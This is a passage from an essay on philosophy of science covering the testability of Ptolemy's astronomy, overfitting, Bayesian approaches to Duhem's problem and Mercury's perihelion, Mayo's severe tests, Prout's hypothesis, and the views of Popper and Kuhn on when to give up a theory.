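No closed orbit could therefore refute the bare claim that planets move on some number of circles. Ptolemy claimed much more. To place Mars along the zodiac, he needed seven numbers: the size of the epicycle, the distance and direction of the Earth from the centre, two speeds and two starting positions. He worked these out from dated observations, and the model then gave a position for every other date. Those positions could be checked against the sky, and some were wrong by up to 5 degrees.

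*La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo* (2010) treats the irrefutability of Ptolemy's theory as "a bit of a cliché". Carman and Díez, in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, go further and credit him with successfully predicting facts he had not used to build his theory. Vincenzo Crupi gives an example in his chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes*, edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Ptolemy's arrangement implies that the lit part of Mars's disc grows before the planet is opposite the Sun and shrinks afterwards. This is correct, although nobody could see it without a telescope.

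Astronomers are accused of adjusting their circle models to fit the observations, and they could have done so. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) reports that fairly simple extensions of the circle models of the time, some with one or two extra epicycles, would have been accurate enough to match Tycho's observations. The observed positions of the planets alone would then have given astronomers little reason to abandon circles.

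### The Moon's size and the phases of Venus

Hipparchus had modelled the Moon with one deferent and one epicycle, based on observations of eclipses. The model worked at new and full moon, when eclipses occur, but Ptolemy found that it failed at other times. Around half moon, the Moon strayed further from its average position than the epicycle allowed. Ptolemy therefore added a mechanism that pulls the whole epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, so that the epicycle looks larger and shifts the Moon's apparent position more.

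The mechanism corrected the Moon's predicted direction but made its predicted distance less accurate. In Hipparchus's model, with Ptolemy's epicycle radius of 5¼ units and a deferent radius of 60, the Moon stays between 54¾ and 65¼ units away. Its apparent width should therefore vary by about 19%, not far from the true figure of about 14%. In Ptolemy's model, the Moon comes much closer at half moon, so it should sometimes look far larger than it ever does. Gallavotti notes that nobody knows why this did not seem to worry Ptolemy.

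One likely reason is that astronomers used the model to find the Moon's direction and had little use for its distance. They tolerated the error for well over a thousand years, though anyone could notice it by looking at the Moon. Copernicus did object to it. Using a second epicycle, he predicted the Moon's direction about as well as Ptolemy had, without bringing the Moon so close to the Earth.

The phases of Venus had more serious consequences. Venus never appears far from the Sun, so Ptolemy kept the centre of its epicycle on the line from the Earth to the Sun. He had to decide whether Venus was nearer or farther than the Sun. Some astronomers had put it beyond the Sun because nobody had seen it cross the Sun's face. Ptolemy thought this argument uncertain and followed an older tradition that put it nearer.

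Venus shines by reflected sunlight. If it always stayed on the near side of the Sun, where Ptolemy placed it, people on Earth would never see more than half of its disc lit, and if it always stayed beyond the Sun, they would never see a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw both a small, nearly full disc and a large crescent through his telescope. Venus must therefore pass behind the Sun as well as in front of it. No change to the speeds or sizes of Ptolemy's circles could produce both phases while Venus remained on one side of the Sun.

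Galileo's observation did not show that the Earth moves, because Tycho had already proposed a system with a stationary Earth that gives exactly the same phases as Copernicus's. In Tycho's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Part of this idea was ancient. Hanson quotes the late Roman writer Martianus Capella, who had Mercury and Venus circle the Sun. Crupi points out that an astronomer could turn Ptolemy's system into Tycho's by moving the Sun to the centre of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus, without otherwise changing any planet's path round the Earth. Astronomers who wanted a stationary Earth could therefore give up Ptolemy's arrangement easily. More direct evidence of the Earth's motion came only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

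### What extra adjustable quantities cost

An astronomer who kept adding circles would fit past observations better and better, but might well predict new ones worse. Each new circle adds three adjustable numbers: a radius, a speed and a starting angle. Those numbers can match errors in the observations as well as the planet's motion.

Suppose, for example, that a quantity y is always twice x, and someone measures y at five values of x with errors of 0.2 to 0.4. They separately fit a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, and a polynomial of degree four, which has five and can pass through every point.

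| x | Measured y | Straight line | Five-number curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.06 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.05 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.04 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 8.03 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 10.02 | 10.2 |
| 6 | not yet measured (true value 12) | 12.01 | 22.3 |

The curve fits the five measurements perfectly but misses the next value by more than 10. The example is extreme because the measurement errors alternate between too high and too low. With random errors, the curve's prediction at x = 6 is still typically off by about 16 times the error of a single measurement, while the line's is off by about the error of one measurement.

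Statisticians call this *overfitting*. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used it to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. They drew on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which gives a way to estimate, under certain conditions, how well a family of curves will predict new data of the same kind. The estimate is the logarithm of the probability that the family's best-fitting curve gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable quantities. The subtraction is needed because a more flexible family will fit some of the noise. If the typical measurement error in the example is 0.4, the five-number curve gains about 1.7 over the line for its better fit but loses 3 for its three extra numbers, so the line scores higher.

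On this account, an extra adjustable quantity is worth having if it improves the fit enough. Ptolemy's equant would probably meet this standard, since it brought the model closer to how planets move. Bayesian methods also penalise adjustable quantities, but they calculate the penalty differently.

Another safeguard is to fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest, which statisticians call cross-validation. A line fitted to the first four measurements predicts 9.75 for the fifth, close to the measured 10.2, while a curve with four adjustable numbers, drawn through the same four points, predicts 4.5. Someone choosing between them can see that the line predicts better without knowing the true rule.

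### Did Copernicus already have better evidence?

Crupi uses a similar idea to reopen an old argument about Copernicus. Many historians and philosophers hold that Copernicus's early followers were right by luck, because his system and Ptolemy's could both account for every important observation known around 1600. In 1975 the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued instead that long-known facts supported Copernicus's theory in the way novel predictions would, because he had not designed it to fit them. Thomason replied in 1992 that Copernicus surely did have some of these facts in mind, such as the planets' backward motion.

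Crupi responds by setting aside what Copernicus was thinking and examining what the theory's claims logically imply. In his version, a known fact strongly supports a theory's core claims if they imply it when combined with another, independent observation, but not by themselves.

For example, Mars always appears to move backwards around the time when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's system implies this once observations place Mars outside the Earth's orbit, because Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, passing between it and the Sun. Ptolemy's core claims, that the Earth is still and the planets go round it on a few circles, don't determine the timing. He got it right by matching each outer planet's motion on its epicycle to the Sun's motion.

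Crupi lists nine such facts, including that the backward arcs get shorter from Mars to Jupiter to Saturn. He thinks Kepler saw their importance. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius had dismissed Copernicus's success, arguing that true conclusions can follow from false premises. Kepler wrote in 1596 that someone who puts the Sun at the centre can "infer one phenomenon from another", which is close to Crupi's test.

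Crupi makes a good case against Ptolemy but a weaker one against Tycho. He treats Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's, with the same core claims. In Tycho's system the planets circle the Sun, so they move relative to the Earth just as they do in Copernicus's system. If that claim about the planets is part of Tycho's core, his system can explain the same facts in much the same way. The nine facts are therefore better evidence that the planets circle the Sun than that the Earth moves.

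Crupi himself raises another difficulty. Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew these facts, yet by the usual account he persuaded hardly anyone. Crupi prefers the historian Lucio Russo's theory that later Greek astronomers did adopt the idea, in works now lost, but he admits that this is far from the mainstream view. A simpler explanation is that astronomers saw that such facts favoured a Sun-centred system but thought the objections to a moving Earth were stronger. Tycho, at least, seems to have reasoned this way. Kuhn writes in *The Copernican Revolution* that the harmonies of Copernicus's system probably made Tycho less satisfied with Ptolemy's, but did not outweigh the difficulties of a moving Earth.

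## Calculating how far a result counts against a theory

Tycho had to weigh the harmonies of Copernicus's system against the difficulties of a moving Earth. Bayes' rule is a way to do this kind of weighing with numbers, by calculating how much a new result should raise or lower confidence in a hypothesis. Some philosophers think it can also show how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses.

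### Bayes' rule

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, imagine a friend, known for pranks, who offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore, with the friend winning on heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so a single tail would rule it out. A fair coin lands heads only half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads, and five heads in a row multiply them by 32.

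The number 32 is a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor

The odds before the result come from each hypothesis's *prior probability*, which is how probable someone judges it to be before counting the new result. If you thought a trick coin as likely as a fair one, the odds after five heads are 32 to 1 in favor of a trick coin. If you trusted your friend and put the odds of a trick coin at 1 to 100, they are now 32 to 100, a probability of about 24%.

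Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H given a result E as P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(E) is the probability of the result averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

### Dividing the blame

The best-known attempt to apply the rule to Duhem's problem concerns the Moon, which astronomers had observed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers regarded the agreement as a triumph. Adams, who had also worked on Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer gave the observed speeding up, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. Instead of rejecting the theory, they gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.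 If the Earth turns more slowly, days get longer and the Moon travels further in each one, so it seems to speed up.

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) restates a calculation he published in 1979 to show that this reaction was rational. He estimated that a typical astronomer, before learning of the conflict, would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary a probability of 0.6. He treated the two as independent. Each could be true or false, which gives four possible combinations.

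| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Prior probability | Probability of the result | Prior × probability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.02006. The combinations in which Newton's theory is true contribute 0.018 of this, so the theory's new probability is 0.018/0.02006, or about 0.897, only slightly lower than before. The auxiliary's probability has dropped sharply, to 0.00006/0.02006, or about 0.003.

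The 0.05 is the chance that an unknown influence on the Earth's rotation would change the Moon's apparent motion in the right direction and by the right amount, to within 10%. To get the 0.001, Dorling multiplied 0.05 by 1/50, because he guessed that astronomers gave only about 2% of their total probability for rivals of Newton's theory to those in which the Moon would speed up by roughly this much. Most of the serious rivals had the same difficulty as Newton's. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel did imply such an effect, but it was usually far too large.

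The conclusion depends mainly on this 2%. In the next table, only the probability of the result when Newton's theory is false and the auxiliary is true changes.

| Probability of the result if only the theory is false | Theory afterwards (0.9 before) | Auxiliary afterwards (0.6 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

If rival theories imply exactly the observed value, the theory becomes less probable and the auxiliary hypothesis more probable. This is roughly what happened to Newton's law of gravitation in 1915, when Einstein's theory accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

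The priors matter less than one might expect. When Dorling reverses them, with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory falls only to 0.56 while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. He concludes that the least probable hypothesis in a group will not necessarily lose the most probability. He also thinks a similar defence works badly in the social sciences because plausible rivals that predict the awkward result are usually easy to find there. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. According to Dorling, nearly all rival theories implied that they would rise, so the rise counted heavily against Marx's theory itself.

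The philosopher Michael Strevens later proposed a simpler rule, which calculates how probable each hypothesis is given only that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. With Dorling's original priors, this removes the first combination and leaves the others in proportion, so the theory ends at 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, and the auxiliary at 0.13. Under this rule the less probable hypothesis always loses more probability. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the rule leaves out too much, because scientists learn more from a real result than that one of the two is false. The omission can matter a great deal with the reversed priors, where Strevens's rule leaves the theory at 0.13 and the auxiliary at 0.78, almost the opposite of Dorling's answer. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate one part of a result's effect, not to estimate all of it. That is a fair defence of the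 rule, but scientists deciding what to doubt need the whole effect, including how well the rivals explain the result.

### Relativity against an adjustable Newtonian law

For Mercury, the rival explanations are defined well enough to compare directly. Jefferys and Berger did so from the viewpoint of an observer in the early 1920s, using data from Charles Lane Poor, a Columbia University astronomer who rejected relativity and still believed that a ring of matter was pulling on Mercury. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds per century and relativity's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger convert his uncertainty for the unexplained advance to a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 2.0.

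They assume that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which large errors are very rare. If relativity is right, the probability density at an advance of 41.6 arcseconds is 0.16 per arcsecond. They use a density because the advance can take any value.

The other hypothesis is a "fudged" Newtonian theory, which covers an unseen planet, a ring, a flattened Sun and a changed exponent. Astronomers could adjust each of these to fit Mercury, so it is hard to say what they predicted. Jefferys and Berger reason that small departures from Newton's law were more believable than large ones, and that an effect of about 100 arcseconds on Mercury would have come with visible disturbances of Venus, the Earth and Mars. They therefore use a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50. Its density at 41.6 is 0.0056. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0056, using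 the unrounded values, gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of relativity.

If astronomers set the adjustable theory to give exactly 41.6, its density is 0.20, slightly higher than relativity's. It loses because nobody had a reason before the measurement to choose 41.6 over 10, 70 or −30, so its probability was spread thinly over all of these values. This is the Bayesian penalty for adjustable quantities. It depends on how wide a range of results they allow, whereas the forecasting penalty that Akaike derived depends on how many of them there are. The allowed range here is 25 times the measurement error, which accounts for almost all of the factor of 28.6.

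Someone can therefore inflate the factor by assuming an absurdly wide range. With a standard deviation of 500, it would be about 200. Jefferys and Berger deal with this by finding the width that most helps the Newtonian side, which still gives a factor of 27.76. They then drop the normal distribution and assume only that the curve is symmetrical about zero and never rises on either side of it, and the factor is still at least 15.

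The factor of 28.6 depends partly on the assumption of symmetry. Jefferys and Berger defend this assumption for theories that could move the perihelion either way, but an inner planet or a flattened Sun would move it only forwards. Without the backward half of the curve, the density at 41.6 doubles and the factor drops to about 14. The factor also depends on the measurement error. With the figure Einstein used in 1915, 45 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 5, the original method also gives about 14, if the 5 is a standard deviation. Mercury's orbit was therefore good but not overwhelming evidence for relativity. Even with a factor of 28.6, someone who had thought an adjusted Newtonian theory 100 times more probable than relativity should still have preferred it by about 3.5 to 1.

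### Relativity against Newton plus Vulcan

In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) reaches a very different number. He argues that what people call refutation is a sharp drop in a theory's probability relative to a rival's. His two cases are attempts to save Newton's law by proposing an extra planet, which worked for Neptune but not for Vulcan.

For Neptune, Costa compares the hypothesis of an unseen planet, whose pull on Uranus could have various strengths, with the hypothesis that the errors in Uranus's predicted positions were random. The Bayes factor in favour of the planet is

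B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ))

Here z is the estimated strength of the pull divided by its standard error, and λ is the square of the range of strengths thought possible, divided by the square of the same error. The first part is the penalty for the adjustable strength, and the second is the reward for fitting the data. Suppose the range is ten times the error, so that λ is 100. If the pull is twice its standard error, B is about 0.7, so the data slightly favour random errors. If it is five times its standard error, B is about 24,000. A better fit can therefore easily outweigh the penalty for an adjustable quantity. The formula somewhat overstates the case for the planet, because it takes the planet's position as given, whereas Le Verrier had to work that out from the same data.

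For Mercury, Costa takes the perihelion advance as 43 arcseconds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability density of this result is 0.798 under relativity. For Newton plus Vulcan, he assumes that the planet's effect on the perihelion is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20, which gives a density of about 0.002. The Bayes factor is about 400 in favour of relativity.

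He then adds the failure to find Vulcan. He represents all the searches by one number, w, which acts like a direct measurement of how far Vulcan moves the perihelion. He sets w to zero and its standard deviation to 5. This narrows the range of possible effects from 20 to 4.85, the density falls to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the Bayes factor becomes 6 × 10¹⁷. (His inputs actually give about 7.5 × 10¹⁷, but the difference is unimportant here.)

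| | Jefferys and Berger | Costa, before the searches | Costa, after the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival to relativity | Any adjustable Newtonian theory | Newton plus Vulcan | Newton plus Vulcan |
| Measured advance (arcseconds per century) | 41.6 ± 2.0 | 43 ± 0.5 | 43 ± 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the Newtonian effect | 50 | 20 | 4.85 |
| Density under relativity | 0.16 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Density under the rival | 0.0056 | 0.002 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
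| Bayes factor | 28.6 | about 400 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The gap between 28.6 and 400 comes from the inputs. Costa's smaller measurement error makes the density under relativity about five times higher, and his narrower range for the Newtonian effect makes the rival's density about three times lower. His choice of 20 isn't generous to Vulcan, although he calls it that, because it places 43 more than two standard deviations from the centre. A value of 43 would have reduced the factor to about 140.

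The factor rises from 400 to 6 × 10¹⁷ because the searches added evidence and because of the shape of the normal curve. After the searches, 43 arcseconds is almost nine standard deviations from zero, where the curve is so thin that small changes in the assumptions have enormous effects. If the standard deviation of w were 10 instead of 5, the factor would be about 1.8 million. If, even after the searches, there were a 1 in 100 chance that astronomers had looked in a way that could not reveal the matter responsible, the rival's density would be at least a hundredth of 0.002, and the factor would be at most about 40,000.

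Photographs taken during eclipses could show a planet, but they revealed little about the mass of Seeliger's dust. Costa's number is therefore evidence against a planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not measure the strength of the case against every form of Newtonian theory. Even for the planet, the searches justify a large factor, but not one with seventeen zeros.

### Evidence that was already known

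Both calculations assume that the 43 arcseconds could raise the probability of relativity. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that a Bayesian is not entitled to assume this. Weinstein sets out Glymour's argument for the case of Mercury. By 1915 Einstein had known about the advance for years. If he was certain of it, then its probability, P(E), was 1. Its probability given relativity, P(E|T), was also 1, because a fact that is certain stays certain whichever theory one assumes. Bayes' rule then gives P(T|E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T), so the advance could not support relativity. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. The result is awkward because physicists have generally regarded Mercury's orbit as some of the best early evidence for Einstein's theory.

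One reply, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983 from a suggestion of Glymour's, is that Einstein did learn something new in November 1915, namely that his theory implied the 43 arcseconds. Bas van Fraassen gave a similar answer. But standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical or mathematical truth, whether or not anyone has proved it, so Garber had to modify it to let such a discovery count.

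Howson's more basic objection, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), is that Garber's view makes the evidence for relativity a fact about what follows from its equations, rather than the motion of Mercury. Howson accepts that Einstein's discovery of this fact made physicists more confident in relativity, but he denies that this makes the discovery the evidence, since a drug might also make someone more confident in the theory.

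Another reply is to imagine what Einstein would have believed if he had not known about the advance. Howson once defended this reply in a textbook with Peter Urbach, but by 2017 he had given it up. Astronomers had discussed the advance for half a century, so it may be too closely connected to the rest of their knowledge to remove on its own. He also thinks the reply is inconsistent if probabilities are supposed to be a person's actual degrees of belief, since people do not doubt what they know.

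Howson's own solution is the *objective Bayesian* view, which treats a probability as a relation between a statement and some stated information rather than as anyone's current belief. The relation is much like logical implication between statements. One can then ask how probable an advance of 43 arcseconds is, given relativity and the other physics of 1915 but leaving out the observations of Mercury, and ask the same for Newton's theory. It makes no difference when anyone learned of the advance. William Jefferys similarly argues, in the comments under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog post *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), that P(E) means nothing until someone says what information it depends on.

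This seems the better answer to how strongly the 43 arcseconds supports relativity, while Garber's reply is a reasonable account of why physicists changed their minds when they did. But Howson overstates the support. He compares relativity with an unmodified Newtonian theory, under which the observed advance is extremely improbable, and says that no one took any other rival seriously. Many astronomers still took Seeliger's dust seriously in 1915, so Jefferys and Berger's adjustable theory is the fairer comparison.

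### Where the numbers come from

A Bayes factor alone is not enough to decide what to believe. Howson imagines someone who tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times, and then considers a hypothesis that combines the observed number of heads with the claim that most of the Moon is green cheese. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, much higher than a fair coin does, but nobody would believe it. A real example is Gerber's law of 1898, which, like relativity, gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds without an adjustable constant. In Jefferys and Berger's calculation, it would have the same Bayes factor as relativity, 28.6. Any preference for Einstein's theory must rest on something else, such as other evidence or a higher prior probability for a theory with a sound derivation.

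Bayesians disagree about how to choose priors. Some accept that priors are personal and will differ between scientists. Others look for rules to fix them, but no rule is generally accepted. Howson suggests judging relativity's prior by its simplicity, by how it reproduces Newton's law in weak gravity, and by what leading physicists thought of it. He doesn't turn these into a number, and argues that none is needed when the Bayes factor is very large. That is true for a factor in the millions, but with a factor of 28.6 or 14, the choice of prior still decides which theory ends up more probable.

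Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, in which the student knows which hypothesis scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that lead to blaming it. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis would reverse the verdict, and the arithmetic would be equally correct. She concludes that Duhem's problem returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities. Hartmann, who defends Bayesian methods in general, also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. The philosopher John Norton complains more broadly of "spurious precision" in Bayesian analysis, and holds that nobody should introduce a probability unless background facts justify it.

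Dorling has a partial answer to Mayo. He says he chose his inputs as the best guesses about what astronomers believed, without first checking where they led, and that large changes to them don't alter the verdict. Mayo mentions advice from the philosopher Abner Shimony to keep priors fairly low, to leave room for theories that nobody has considered. If the prior for Newton's theory is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the theory's probability falls to 0.49 and the auxiliary's to 0.015, so the result still counts mainly against the auxiliary.

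Unconsidered theories are a bigger problem for calculating the probability of the result if Newton's theory is false, because that probability is an average over every possible rival. Dorling says his 2% allows for unknown rivals, but nobody can calculate what an unknown theory implies. An astronomer in 1890 estimating how probable Mercury's 43 arcseconds would be if Newton were wrong could not have included general relativity, which was still unknown and was the rival that mattered most. A Bayes factor between two named theories avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any other theory, but it shows only which of the two is better supported, and both could be false.

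Dorling also leaves out the possibility of further errors in the observations or the corrected calculation. He gives the result a probability of zero if the theory and the auxiliary are both true, but his own example should have suggested otherwise, since astronomers had already relied on a faulty calculation by Laplace. If there was a 1% chance of getting the conflicting result through another mistake, the auxiliary's final probability is 0.21 instead of 0.003, while the theory's rises slightly to 0.92. The result still does not count much against Newton's theory, but it no longer supports near certainty about tidal friction.

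### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo would reject the 0.003 for a different reason. In her view, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Prior degrees of belief play no part in this, and she thinks they would only bias the reading of an experiment meant to find out which hypothesis is right.

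She distinguishes having grounds to blame an auxiliary from lacking grounds to clear it. In Dorling's description of the Moon case, the evidence that tidal friction was negligible was lukewarm, so the auxiliary had not passed a severe test. This explains why astronomers did not count the result against Newton's theory, since the fault could easily have been elsewhere. But it doesn't show that tidal friction was the cause, because the claim that friction was slowing the Earth by the right amount would have to pass its own severe test. Until then, scientists can leave the question open, whereas under Dorling's calculation the blame always falls somewhere.

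Mayo's account is closer to how the OPERA team dealt with neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists found a loose optical fibre, measured the delay it caused, and checked the explanation against data from another detector. They did not settle the matter by reporting a low probability that neutrinos outrun light. Mayo remarks that scientists who offered only their degrees of belief would be told to go and get evidence.

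But it is hard to avoid prior judgements altogether. Physicists looked so hard for a fault in OPERA because relativity had survived many earlier tests, and a less surprising result might have had less scrutiny. Mayo agrees that background knowledge is needed, as long as it comes from earlier tests and not from opinion. Judging how severe a test was also means estimating how often it would have missed an error, and such estimates can be as uncertain as Dorling's inputs. Even a rough Bayesian calculation can help a scientist decide which assumption to check first, but Mayo's demand for a separate test is the safer standard for announcing that an assumption is false.

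Her view also leads Mayo to argue, in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, that Mercury's orbit was better evidence for relativity than the bending of starlight, precisely because astronomers had known about the orbit for so long. They had spent decades trying to explain it in other ways, and those explanations had been ad hoc and had failed severe tests. In 1919 nobody had yet tried to find another explanation for the bending of light. Many people think the starlight was the more impressive test, since nobody had measured its bending before Einstein predicted it.

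Costa's w stands for part of the same history. For Mayo, though, the strength of that evidence would depend on what each search was able to detect. The searches could have found a bright planet but not a thin cloud of dust.

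## When to give up a theory

A severe test or a Bayes factor helps scientists judge how one result bears on one hypothesis. Scientists also have to decide when to stop working with a large theory that has many successes and several unexplained results. Philosophers have proposed competing rules for this decision, and much of their debate goes back to a conference in London in July 1965. Thomas Kuhn compared his view of science with Karl Popper's there, in a session that Popper chaired. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, and Paul Feyerabend were also meant to give main papers, but their papers arrived only after the conference.

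### Popper's rule

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it, and he asked scientists to say in advance which results would make them give it up. He admired Einstein for writing that general relativity would be untenable if light leaving a strong gravitational field did not shift towards the red. He complained that Marxists and Freudians named no such result. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) sums up Popper's approach as boldness in proposing theories and austerity in refuting them.

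Popper held that scientists can treat a theory as refuted only after they establish a reproducible effect that contradicts it and describe that effect in a low-level hypothesis that has passed tests of its own. People often reduce his view to the rule that one failed prediction refutes a theory, but he did not think a stray reading was enough. He also wrote in 1934 that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, since its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable or expect the conflict to disappear with better understanding. By his standard, the steady excess in the advance of Mercury's perihelion, which Le Verrier found across many transits, would have been a much better candidate for refuting Newton's theory of gravity than one late transit.

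Popper also allowed scientists to save a theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, provided the change makes the whole system more testable. Proposing an unseen planet, such as Neptune or Vulcan, meets this condition because astronomers can look for it, but proposing a dust cloud positioned to disturb almost nothing except Mercury hardly does. In a 1940 footnote, he granted that some dogmatism is useful, because scientists who give up a theory too early never find out how strong it is.

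This is a good rule for judging a rescue, but it is less helpful once the rescues have failed. Popper wrote that scientists generally regard a well-tested falsification as final. This suggests that astronomers should have rejected Newton's law once the searches for Vulcan failed, but as Lakatos points out, they rejected it only because of Einstein's theory. A falsification that scientists regard as final can also prove mistaken, as happened with the atomic weight of chlorine.

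### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English physician William Prout claimed, in an anonymous paper, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. He knew that many measured weights did not fit and blamed impurities in the samples. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was the most persistent exception. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas made careful measurements and concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation.

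Prout's supporters disagreed, and over the following decades chemists suggested several explanations for the weight of chlorine.

| Explanation | What it implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The samples were impure (Prout, 1815) | Better purification should bring the weight closer to a whole number | It stayed near 35.5 |
| The basic unit is half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight (Jean-Baptiste Dumas, 1850s) | With a quarter unit, no weight can be more than 0.125 from a multiple | Stas's precise weights still missed the multiples |
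| The experimental methods were imperfect (Jean Charles de Marignac, 1860) | Better methods should remove the discrepancy | They did not |
| The measured weight is an average over atoms of different weights (William Crookes, 1886) | Repeated chemical separation should sort the atoms | His theories of how to separate them were false |
| Chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that react alike but differ in weight (after 1910) | Physical methods should separate the atoms | Francis Aston found weights of 35 and 37 |

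About 76% of chlorine atoms have a weight of 34.97 on the modern scale, and 24% have a weight of 36.97, which gives an average of 35.45. Stas had therefore measured chlorine correctly. The mistake was in an auxiliary hypothesis that chemists had not thought to question, namely that chemical methods can separate any two different pure elements. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used similar reasoning in 1871 when he argued that all hydrogen molecules must have the same mass, because otherwise someone could have separated the heavier ones. Chemists learned in the 1930s that about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 weighs twice as much as the others.

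Lakatos uses this case to argue against Popper. Stas's "refutation" combined two claims, that chlorine is a pure element and that its atomic weight is 35.5, and chemists later gave up the supposedly secure claim about purity. Lakatos saw no reason at any point to eliminate Prout's programme.

He also writes that Prout's theory prevailed in the end, which is too generous. Chlorine-35 weighs 34.70 times as much as ordinary hydrogen, not 35 times, because its nucleus contains neutrons as well as protons and the particles lose a little mass when they bind. Prout was right that atoms are built from a small number of similar units, but wrong that the units are hydrogen atoms and that atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's.

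Still, Prout had noticed a real pattern. On the modern scale, 16 of the first 20 elements have atomic weights within 0.1 of a whole number, when about four would by chance. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt put the odds against such a coincidence at about 1,000 to 1. A chemist in 1860 therefore had good evidence that the weights were not random, and equally good evidence that Prout's explanation was false as it stood. Popper's test for rescues separates the better responses from the worse. Anyone could check whether purer samples gave a different weight, whereas shrinking the unit made the hypothesis easier to satisfy whatever the weights were.

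### Kuhn's puzzles and crises

Kuhn thought Popper had mistaken rare events for ordinary science. In his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), he says most scientists spend their careers on what he calls normal science, in which they take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. He chose the word "puzzle" because people who cannot finish a crossword blame themselves. A researcher might guess, for example, that a certain ingredient in the food is making laboratory rats obese, and test the guess. If the guess is wrong, colleagues doubt the researcher's ingenuity rather than the theory.

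In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists usually treat an unexplained result as an unsolved puzzle. It can become more serious if the best people in the field fail to explain it for a long time, or if it casts doubt on a fundamental part of the theory, as the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether did for Maxwell's theory of light. It can also become more serious if it blocks practical work, as astronomical errors did with calendar design before Copernicus. If enough scientists lose confidence in the theory, the field enters a crisis and people start to propose alternatives. But Kuhn insisted that scientists reject a theory only when they accept another, because someone who rejects it with nothing to replace it has stopped doing science in that field.

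Mercury's orbit fits this account only in part. The discrepancy met two of Kuhn's conditions, since it lasted for more than half a century and led several astronomers to question the law of gravity. But there was no crisis, and astronomers could ignore 43 arcseconds per century in most of their work. Kuhn's example of Copernicus is weaker still, since Gingerich found little sign of a crisis in the tables that astronomers were using. Feyerabend noticed that Kuhn writes in one passage that Copernicus's proposal "created an increasing crisis" for the older astronomy, which would mean that the rival theory came before the crisis.

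Kuhn described the conditions under which an anomaly tends to worry scientists, but he didn't say how long they should tolerate one, or what they should do if it meets one condition but not another. Lakatos complained that Kuhn's account made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". Kuhn rejected the charge. He said that scientists share standards such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but that reasonable people can weigh them differently.

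### Lakatos's research programmes

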